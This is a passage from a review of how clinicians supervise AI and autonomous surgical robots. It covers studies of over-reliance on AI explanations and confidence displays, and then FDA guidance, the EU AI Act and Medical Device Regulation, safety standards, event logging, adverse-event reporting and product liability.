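The table groups decisions by the physicians' own ratings, so it does not prove that the citations caused the difference. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may rate its sources more generously. The resistance figures are also based on only 48 decisions. Still, physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up a correct one.

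Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's answers in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone and 7.2 points higher than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

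Some of the step-by-step format's advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. In a stricter comparison, limited to cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

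In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a bare diagnosis. These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians catch the model's errors. With the ranked list of diagnoses, radiologists accepted the wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Whether the explanation was correct made little difference.

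The experiment closest to supervising a machine took place in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians examine a mannequin with sepsis and choose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe. They asked the physicians whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

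Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stopping. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The 19 physicians for whom eye-tracking worked looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the accompanying explanations or look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. It seems they recognised a bad dose from their own knowledge, which was easier because the unsafe doses were extreme. Every physician had the explanations available, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done without them.

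### Confidence displays and withheld advice

A confidence display indicates how likely the software is to be right, without giving a reason. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who could see confidence scores accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. In another experiment, explanations made people accept more advice but did not improve performance beyond what the confidence scores achieved. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written and visual explanations improved reliance only slightly, and neither improvement was statistically significant. A confidence display, however, helped people follow the software when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong.

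Such a display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. Jackson and colleagues found only two clinical studies of how showing confidence affects clinicians. In one, showing the software's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the software was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking its answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes hedged answers that made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

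Software can also withhold its uncertain predictions and leave those decisions to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again on respiratory failure. The figures below cover the conditions for which the software's predictions were nearly all wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
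|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. The problem was mostly confined to people who had never used decision support at work, although the study was too small to test that difference formally. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would probably be less reliable at hiding incorrect predictions.

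### Interpretable models in experiments

Hardly any of these studies tested a model that clinicians could follow directly. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* comes close, because it compared AI advice with a clinical prediction rule, a short formula for estimating risk from a patient's signs and symptoms. Using the rule, the 121 participants identified on average 10% of the patients who had strep throat. With the AI they identified 60% to 62%, whether its advice came with the contribution of each symptom, similar past cases or only figures on its overall performance. Participants may have done better with the AI because it detects strep throat better than the rule does, so the result does not show that being able to follow a model harms judgement. The explanations seem to have added little, since participants did about as well with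 the performance figures alone.

Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment on a partly interpretable model that first predicts named concepts and then calculates its answer from them. A surgical version might first predict whether a tube enters the gallbladder and whether the tissue around it is clear. Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement matched the model's performance only when they could correct the concepts. Readable intermediate steps may therefore improve supervision only if people can edit them.

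### Why explanations fail and when they help

Rosenbacke and colleagues review interviews with oncology doctors and pharmacists, some of whom skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, or that delayed a decision. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked in them only for support for what they already believed.

An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that persuasive but poorly calibrated heatmaps can hide a model's failures. Mishra and colleagues found a related effect when 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI. The AI combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications, and the researchers held its accuracy at 75% whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who could see both assessments still followed the AI more when the assessments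 agreed, and did not change their behaviour when the assessments conflicted. A surgeon might similarly take agreement between a robot's two cameras as proof that it has identified the right duct, although both cameras could show the same misleading view.

Clinicians under time pressure have less opportunity to check an AI's advice. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, a time limit made clinicians worse at diagnosis, but relying on the AI brought them back to the level of colleagues with no limit, which is a benefit as long as the AI is right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for the emergency treatment of injured patients. One experienced emergency physician changed some decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations, without being sure the changes were correct. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, some because they did not know whose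 practice the system had learned from.

Explanations help most when they make a mistake easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the more obvious an explanation made the AI's error, the less people accepted wrong answers. Only 15 people saw the most obvious version, but the result fits the bedside experiment, where physicians could recognise an extreme dose at a glance. By contrast, someone viewing a heatmap over low bone density has to work out why that region is irrelevant.

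Less experienced users have more to gain from explanations. In a study of 223 physicians that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, marks on an X-ray improved the diagnoses of internal medicine and emergency doctors but not those of radiologists. Explanations may also mislead less experienced users more easily. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which explanations led lay people to over-rely on AI, while experienced physicians better resisted its mistakes. A trainee supervising a robot could therefore benefit most from its explanations but also be the person least able to reject a wrong one.

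Disagreement gives clinicians a reason to read an explanation properly. When the dermatology physicians first answered wrongly, they ended up with the right answer 65% of the time if they found a supporting citation and 24% if they didn't. Disagreement is visible only if the surgeon commits to an answer before seeing the robot's, as in the proposal to mark the cystic duct first. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, however, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. Seeing the advice first can improve average performance if the advice is mostly right, but marking the duct first is meant for the rare case where the advice is wrong.

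### From diagnosis to a moving robot

None of these experiments put a clinician in charge of a moving robot. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 concerned diagnosis, one concerned guidance during surgery, and two took place in real clinical practice. The percentages cannot be applied to an operating theatre, although some of their causes are probably present there too.

A heatmap over live tissue, like one over an X-ray, doesn't show whether the network identified the highlighted region correctly. If a surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, a bright patch on that duct will look like confirmation. Explanation quality may also vary between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined software that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. At one hospital the explanations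 were more reliable for one group of surgeons than for another, at a second there was no difference, and at a third the difference was reversed.

The experiment with hidden predictions is relevant to robots that hand over control when they are unsure. If a robot marks the vessels it has identified and leaves a doubtful one unmarked, the surgeon may assume no vessel is there. A warning over the doubtful area would be safer than leaving it unmarked, though surgeons would have to learn what the warning means.

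The largest difference between these experiments and supervising a surgical robot is the time available. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, which take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, chooses a new instruction every 3 seconds, so it would choose about 15 more while the surgeon read an explanation of that length for the first. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study had no time limit and usually needed several minutes per patient.

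If a clinician does nothing, advice on a screen has no effect, but an autonomous robot carries on with what it is doing. Over-reliance is therefore likely to be more dangerous with robots, even if surgeons are no more easily persuaded than radiologists.

For clinicians supervising a robot, these results support the second half of premise 3, that post-hoc explanation does not reliably give people the understanding they need. They provide little evidence for the first half because few of the experiments included an interpretable model.

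Explanations are most likely to help a surgeon before the robot moves. A surgeon reviewing a suture plan like STAR's can take a few minutes to compare each planned stitch with the tissue on the screen, and can change the plan without harming the patient. The surgeon can also see a badly placed stitch in the plan itself, without having to infer the mistake from a separate account of how the software chose it.

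## What regulators, standards and liability law require

Neither American nor European law requires a medical robot to use a model that people can understand. The FDA mainly wants evidence that the robot is safe and effective. The European Union requires similar evidence, and in August 2028 its AI Act is due to start requiring that users of medical devices can interpret a system's output and that people can oversee the system. Technical standards mostly cover the movements and forces that reach the patient. Legally, understanding the model matters most after an injury, when someone has to prove what went wrong.

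### Evidence of safety in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and its *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) describes surgical robots as Class II, or moderate risk. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show in a 510(k) submission that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category. The maker of a high-risk Class III device needs premarket approval and has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. An opaque robot can reach the market by any of these routes if the evidence is good enough.

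Adding autonomy can move a device from Class II to premarket approval, according to Agler, the FDA official. Agler lists six ways to reduce the risks of autonomy: human factors testing, bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, tests of precision and accuracy, and validation of the algorithm. Human factors testing comes closest to checking understanding because it shows whether people can use a device safely, but they can pass without knowing how the software decides. The list comes from a talk and has no legal force, though it fits the view, contrary to premise 2, that good evidence can replace understanding.

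FDA authorisation also covers only specific uses. Surgeons commonly use robots to remove the prostate, but the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* notes that the agency has not authorised any robotic surgery system specifically for preventing or treating cancer. A hospital therefore cannot take authorisation as proof that cancer patients live longer after robotic surgery.

American law comes closest to rewarding interpretability in an exemption for software that advises clinicians. Such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that processes medical images or physiological signals does not qualify. A surgical robot that works from camera images would fail for that reason, and also because it acts rather than recommends. Makers of software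 that doesn't qualify, including opaque software, can still submit it for FDA review.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, listed under 24 September in its *CDRH New* (2026). Kelly reports that the 50-page draft covers stability, delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) describes it as apparently the first formal FDA guidance on the subject, 34 years after surgeons in Sacramento first used a robot in a hip replacement.

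The draft covers teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The listed topics make sense for these robots because a tool that responds late keeps moving after the surgeon's hand stops. Interpretability matters much less because the surgeon makes nearly all the decisions.

The draft excludes autonomous robots and robots whose console is outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It therefore doesn't settle what evidence an autonomous robot would need. It also isn't clear whether the draft covers the TSolution One. A surgeon supervises this robot while it mills bone but doesn't teleoperate it, so it fits only part of Medmarc's description of the scope.

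Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The simulation questions matter most for robots that learn their behavior, because they do most of their practice in simulators. If the FDA gave simulated results more weight, it would have to decide how closely they must match results from a physical robot, and the few direct comparisons have produced widely different results.

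Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has made finalising the draft guidance a top priority for fiscal year 2027. Even final guidance contains nonbinding recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law.

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. A workshop cannot create legal requirements, but the agency wanted to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas on how to evaluate benefits and risks, according to its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy, which suggests that the agency is at an early stage.

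Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Their developers will have to plan trials before the FDA has published guidance on such robots.

These documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to change the term, and FDA pages currently use both.

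### Earlier FDA documents on AI and automatic control

The FDA (2025) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that makers describe the model, its performance and the data they used, and give users clear information about the device. It was still a draft in October 2026, and finalising it is another of the priorities Taylor lists.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic" to the people who need it. The phrase "when available" allows for makers that have no logic to communicate. The principles are not binding, and they cover how to communicate well about a device without limiting the kind of model it uses.

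The FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices is final. Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* reported its release on 29 September 2023. These devices measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. For example, a ventilator might give more oxygen when the level in the blood drops. The guidance recommends that makers describe the control algorithm, test it thoroughly and define a fallback mode for when a sensor or the controller fails. It also addresses the risk that clinicians lose track of what the device is doing. The guidance is one of the FDA's most demanding documents about explaining a controller, but the explanation goes to FDA reviewers, who weigh it along with test results.

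Updates are a further problem because each one can change how a learned robot behaves. SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal surgeons, warns that device classification was designed for products with fixed functions, not for hardware combined with AI. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. For instance, the maker of a powered knee could plan to retrain the network that recognises stairs. The plan could allow the new version's release only if it makes no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of recordings, without requiring anyone to know what changed inside the network.

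### Two axes of risk

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other open-ended output. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive vision for regulating these devices. The FDA's paper is probably relevant to a robot such as ArthroCut, the knee-surgery system built on a vision-language model, but not to a spring-and-damper knee.

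The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of independence. The surgical examples below are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| Step | Possible surgical example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Software outlines the ducts on the screen |
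| Directs someone to act | Software tells the surgeon which duct to clip |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | A robot clips the duct while a surgeon watches |
| Acts with full autonomy | A robot clips the duct with nobody watching |

The second axis separates tasks that fall on the same step of the first axis. In the FDA's examples, software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A robot that moves a camera would similarly rank below one that cuts a duct, even if both ran on the same network.

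The grade does not depend on the model's opacity, so a simple rule and a large network would get the same grade if they did the same task with the same possible harm. This suits people who care about results, but a defender of premise 2 would object that two devices with equal independence and equal possible harm can differ in how predictable their failures are.

For evidence, the paper proposes a competency assessment modelled on the training of doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every possible case, so the assessment would sample a device's abilities and then confirm them under more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements to test, none of which requires anyone to be able to follow the model's reasoning. One treats false confidence as a safety failure. Another, for software that carries out multi-step tasks, includes whether it stops for a human check before an irreversible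 action, which for a gallbladder robot would mean before each cut.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that confirmation could include "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care without affecting it. Comparing a surgical robot's choices with the surgeon's would show whether the robot identifies the duct correctly, but not whether it can recover after moving the tissue, because it would not actually move any.

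The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This trade is harder to justify for a surgical robot than for software that drafts advice, where a clinician may catch some of the errors before they reach a patient. By the rule of three, monitoring could need about 3,000 operations to reveal a serious injury that happens in 1 of every 1,000, and by then the robot will have injured three patients on average.

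FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper's ideas for monitoring devices after sale may need new legal powers.

### Interpretable output in the European Union

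The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers surgical robots, medical exoskeletons and artificial legs. It requires makers to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, to keep the device acceptably safe if a single part fails, and to develop and validate software by state-of-the-art methods. Software must also deliver "repeatability, reliability and performance" suited to its purpose. The repeatability requirement does not exclude opaque neural networks, because a frozen network without random steps gives the same command for the same images. Users must be able to understand any instructions or settings a device displays, but that rule does not require them to understand how the software computes its commands.

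The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires makers to design them to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a hospital, not the patient. Makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

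A surgical robot's output is usually a movement or an instruction, such as "clip left tube", and to "interpret" it could mean two things. On a weak reading, the surgeon must know what the robot is about to do and how often it is wrong. On a strong reading, the surgeon must also be able to find out why the network identified that tube as the cystic duct.

The Act's wording mostly supports the weak reading. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act seems to allow systems that have no such ability. The strong reading gets some support from recital 72 of the preamble, which calls for designs that enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. Courts have not had to choose between the readings for medical robots, because the duties do not yet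 apply.

Even the strong reading doesn't clearly require an interpretable model. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post-hoc explanations. A maker could therefore try to comply by adding heatmaps to an opaque network. However, in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

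Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. A safe state is hard to reach when a robot has a needle halfway through the intestine. The requirement could lead makers to plan a safe way to finish or withdraw at each stage, which would help the patient more than a button that cuts the power. The right to override is less useful when the surgeon has stopped paying attention, and the law cannot eliminate that problem, though it can require makers to consider it.

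These articles do little for patients directly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It does not cover a robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Some robots may fall outside the high-risk category. An AI system in a medical device is high-risk only if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment, which most devices in the lowest class, Class I, do not. Manufacturers commonly put external artificial legs in that class. Articles 13 and 14 might therefore not apply to a powered knee with a learned controller, even though its wearer could break a hip if the knee gives way.

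### The 2026 amendments

The duties for medical devices were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to a table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the same date for AI in products under EU safety laws, including medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

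According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I delayed a deal on the omnibus that observers had expected in April. The omnibus's official title, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) quotes in full, names the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery as the laws it amends, but not the Medical Device Regulation.

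A separate proposal could affect medical robots much more. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the Medical Device Regulation and to Annex I of the AI Act. It would move medical devices from Section A of that annex to Section B, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains. Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the law for that type of product.

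The proposal was on a Council working party's agenda for 7 May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). If it becomes law in that form before August 2028, the duty to make a medical robot's output interpretable will be removed before it ever applies. Makers would still have to show under the Medical Device Regulation that their robots are safe, but any duty about interpreting output would depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

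### What technical standards cover

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but regulators give them weight. The FDA accepts conformity with standards it recognises as part of a submission. In the EU, following a standard that the Commission has listed for a law counts as evidence of meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

| Standard | Machines | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
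| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Control of electrical and mechanical hazards, including unintended movement; safety after a single fault |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Rehabilitation robots and medical exoskeletons | Control of hazardous forces and movements where the robot moves the patient's body |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Devices that adjust treatment automatically from body measurements | Specified and tested response to changes and disturbances; a fallback mode |
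| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Safe limits on speed and force; protective stops; control of wrong autonomous decisions |
| IEEE 7001 | Autonomous systems of any kind | Testable levels of transparency for different groups of people |

The first four can all accept an opaque controller. Their approach is to identify what could hurt someone, limit it, and check that the limit works even after a fault, much like the safety filters and monitors that engineers put around a learned policy. They also share the main weakness of those safeguards, which cannot stop a surgical robot from gently clipping the wrong duct.

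IEC 60601-1-10 requires more knowledge of the controller than the other standards do, because the maker has to specify how the controller should respond when the patient's condition changes. This is much easier with an explicit control law. With a neural network, engineers could measure the response in thousands of simulated patients, but they would have to assume that the network behaves similarly in cases that fall between the ones they tested.

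IEC 80601-2-78 does not cover external artificial limbs, which have their own standard, ISO 22523, so a powered prosthetic knee and a powered exoskeleton knee may have to meet different requirements even if they use almost the same equations. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots such as home helpers and devices that support healthy people's movement. ISO has since worked on a revision that widens the standard's scope to service robots in general.

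ISO 13482 is unusual in treating a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable, for example with better sensors, or by limiting the harm a wrong decision can do. If a home robot might mistake a bottle of cleaning fluid for water, the manufacturer could improve its recognition, have it ask the user before pouring, or prevent it from handling bottles. None of these measures requires anyone to know how the robot tells the bottles apart.

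IEEE 7001 is the only one of the five devoted to transparency. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels require documents and training. At higher levels, the system must answer questions about why it just did something and, higher still, about what it would do in another situation. The standard doesn't set a required level for surgical robots, so a hospital would have to write one into its purchase contract. A high level would bring a robot closer to meeting premise 2, provided its answers described how it actually made the decision.

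### What an event log must record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system after sale and check how it is operating. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The maker of a surgical robot therefore has considerable freedom to decide which events the robot records.

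To trace a wrong cut, an investigator would need not only the alarms but also the images, sensor readings, commands and software version that make a rerun possible. A useful log would also record every action by the surgeon and the network's output before any safety filter changed it. Without that output, the investigator cannot tell whether the network produced a dangerous movement or the filter made a safe one dangerous.

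Storage is not a serious obstacle. If a robot sends its motors 20 four-byte numbers 1,000 times a second, an hour of commands takes up 288 megabytes. An hour of video at 10 megabits a second adds 4.5 gigabytes. A hospital could keep thousands of hours of these recordings on ordinary disks, although it would have to protect the patients' privacy.

How long the records are kept may matter more. The Act requires makers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Some injuries take longer than that to appear or to be linked to the robot. If a bile duct slowly narrows after an operation and the patient seeks legal advice a year later, the hospital may already have deleted the log.

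American discussions are at an earlier stage. In its generative AI paper, the FDA raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a foundation model would describe its architecture, training data, known failures and the availability of audit logs. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the maker of the finished device would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

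### What adverse-event reports show

American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died.

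In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 American reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Of all the reports, 14.7% involved burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient, 10.5% involved electrical arcing, and 8.6% involved instruments that moved or operated unintentionally.

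Reports like these are useful for finding recurrent physical faults. If 50 hospitals report that the same part has broken, engineers know which part to inspect. But the reports can't be used to calculate how often a fault happens, because hospitals don't report every event and the database doesn't count operations that went well. A report of a death also doesn't establish that the robot caused it, since the patient may have died of a complication that would have occurred even if the surgery had been done by hand.

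The causes of software errors are even harder to find. If an instrument moves unexpectedly, the cause could be a worn cable, a hand slipping on the controls or an error in the neural network's image analysis. Someone with the log might tell which it was, but a short written report usually isn't enough.

The worst error of a robot controlled by a neural network might not look like a device fault. If the robot mistakenly clips the common bile duct but works mechanically as intended, the hospital may record the injury as a known complication of gallbladder surgery, and nobody would then look for a pattern in the network's mistakes. Monitoring of autonomous robots would therefore have to include patients' outcomes as well as malfunctions, and compare those outcomes with those of similar patients treated by surgeons.

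### When the evidence is too complex for a patient

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

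A patient could find it very difficult to prove a defect in an opaque robot. Under Article 9, a patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. A record of the robot's sensor inputs and the commands it issued might help a patient, who could do little with ten million network weights.

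Article 10 then lets the court presume facts that the patient cannot fully prove. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in normal use. A powered knee that suddenly went slack on level ground might count as an obvious malfunction, but a surgical robot that smoothly clipped the wrong duct might not.

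For less obvious cases, a separate presumption applies if the patient faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", in proving the defect or its causal link to the damage, and shows that the defect or the link is likely. The preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity. Recital 48 adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the proof difficult.

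A claimant therefore cannot win by showing only that the robot's software is opaque. Suppose a surgical robot injures a patient's bile duct. The log shows that the robot clipped the common bile duct instead of the cystic duct, and an independent surgeon testifies that the anatomy was clear enough to tell the two apart. A court might find a defect likely and presume it, even though no expert can say what inside the network produced the error. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the surgeon marked the wrong duct and the robot correctly followed the mark.

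The directive gives makers a financial reason to build robots whose decisions they can trace. If someone claims that a spring-and-damper knee caused a fall, its maker can recalculate the command from the log and perhaps show that the knee worked correctly. With an opaque controller, the maker can reproduce the command but may find it harder to persuade a court that the command was appropriate. Good logs and a strong safety record would help in both cases, so the incentive is clearer for traceable behaviour than for interpretable models.

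Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company that never examined how its network identifies ducts could not rely on its own ignorance if suitable tests existed.

A patient normally has three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A log deleted after six months would be gone long before that deadline, and the manufacturer must disclose only evidence it still has. Hospitals and manufacturers would need to keep logs for years for the directive's rules on evidence to work well for robots. National law, not the directive, governs a claim that the surgeon supervised the robot carelessly.

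In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval. Claims about devices cleared through the 510(k) route can more often proceed. If surgical robots need premarket approval because they are autonomous, as Agler says can happen, the FDA will examine them more strictly before sale, but injured patients may find it harder to sue the manufacturer.
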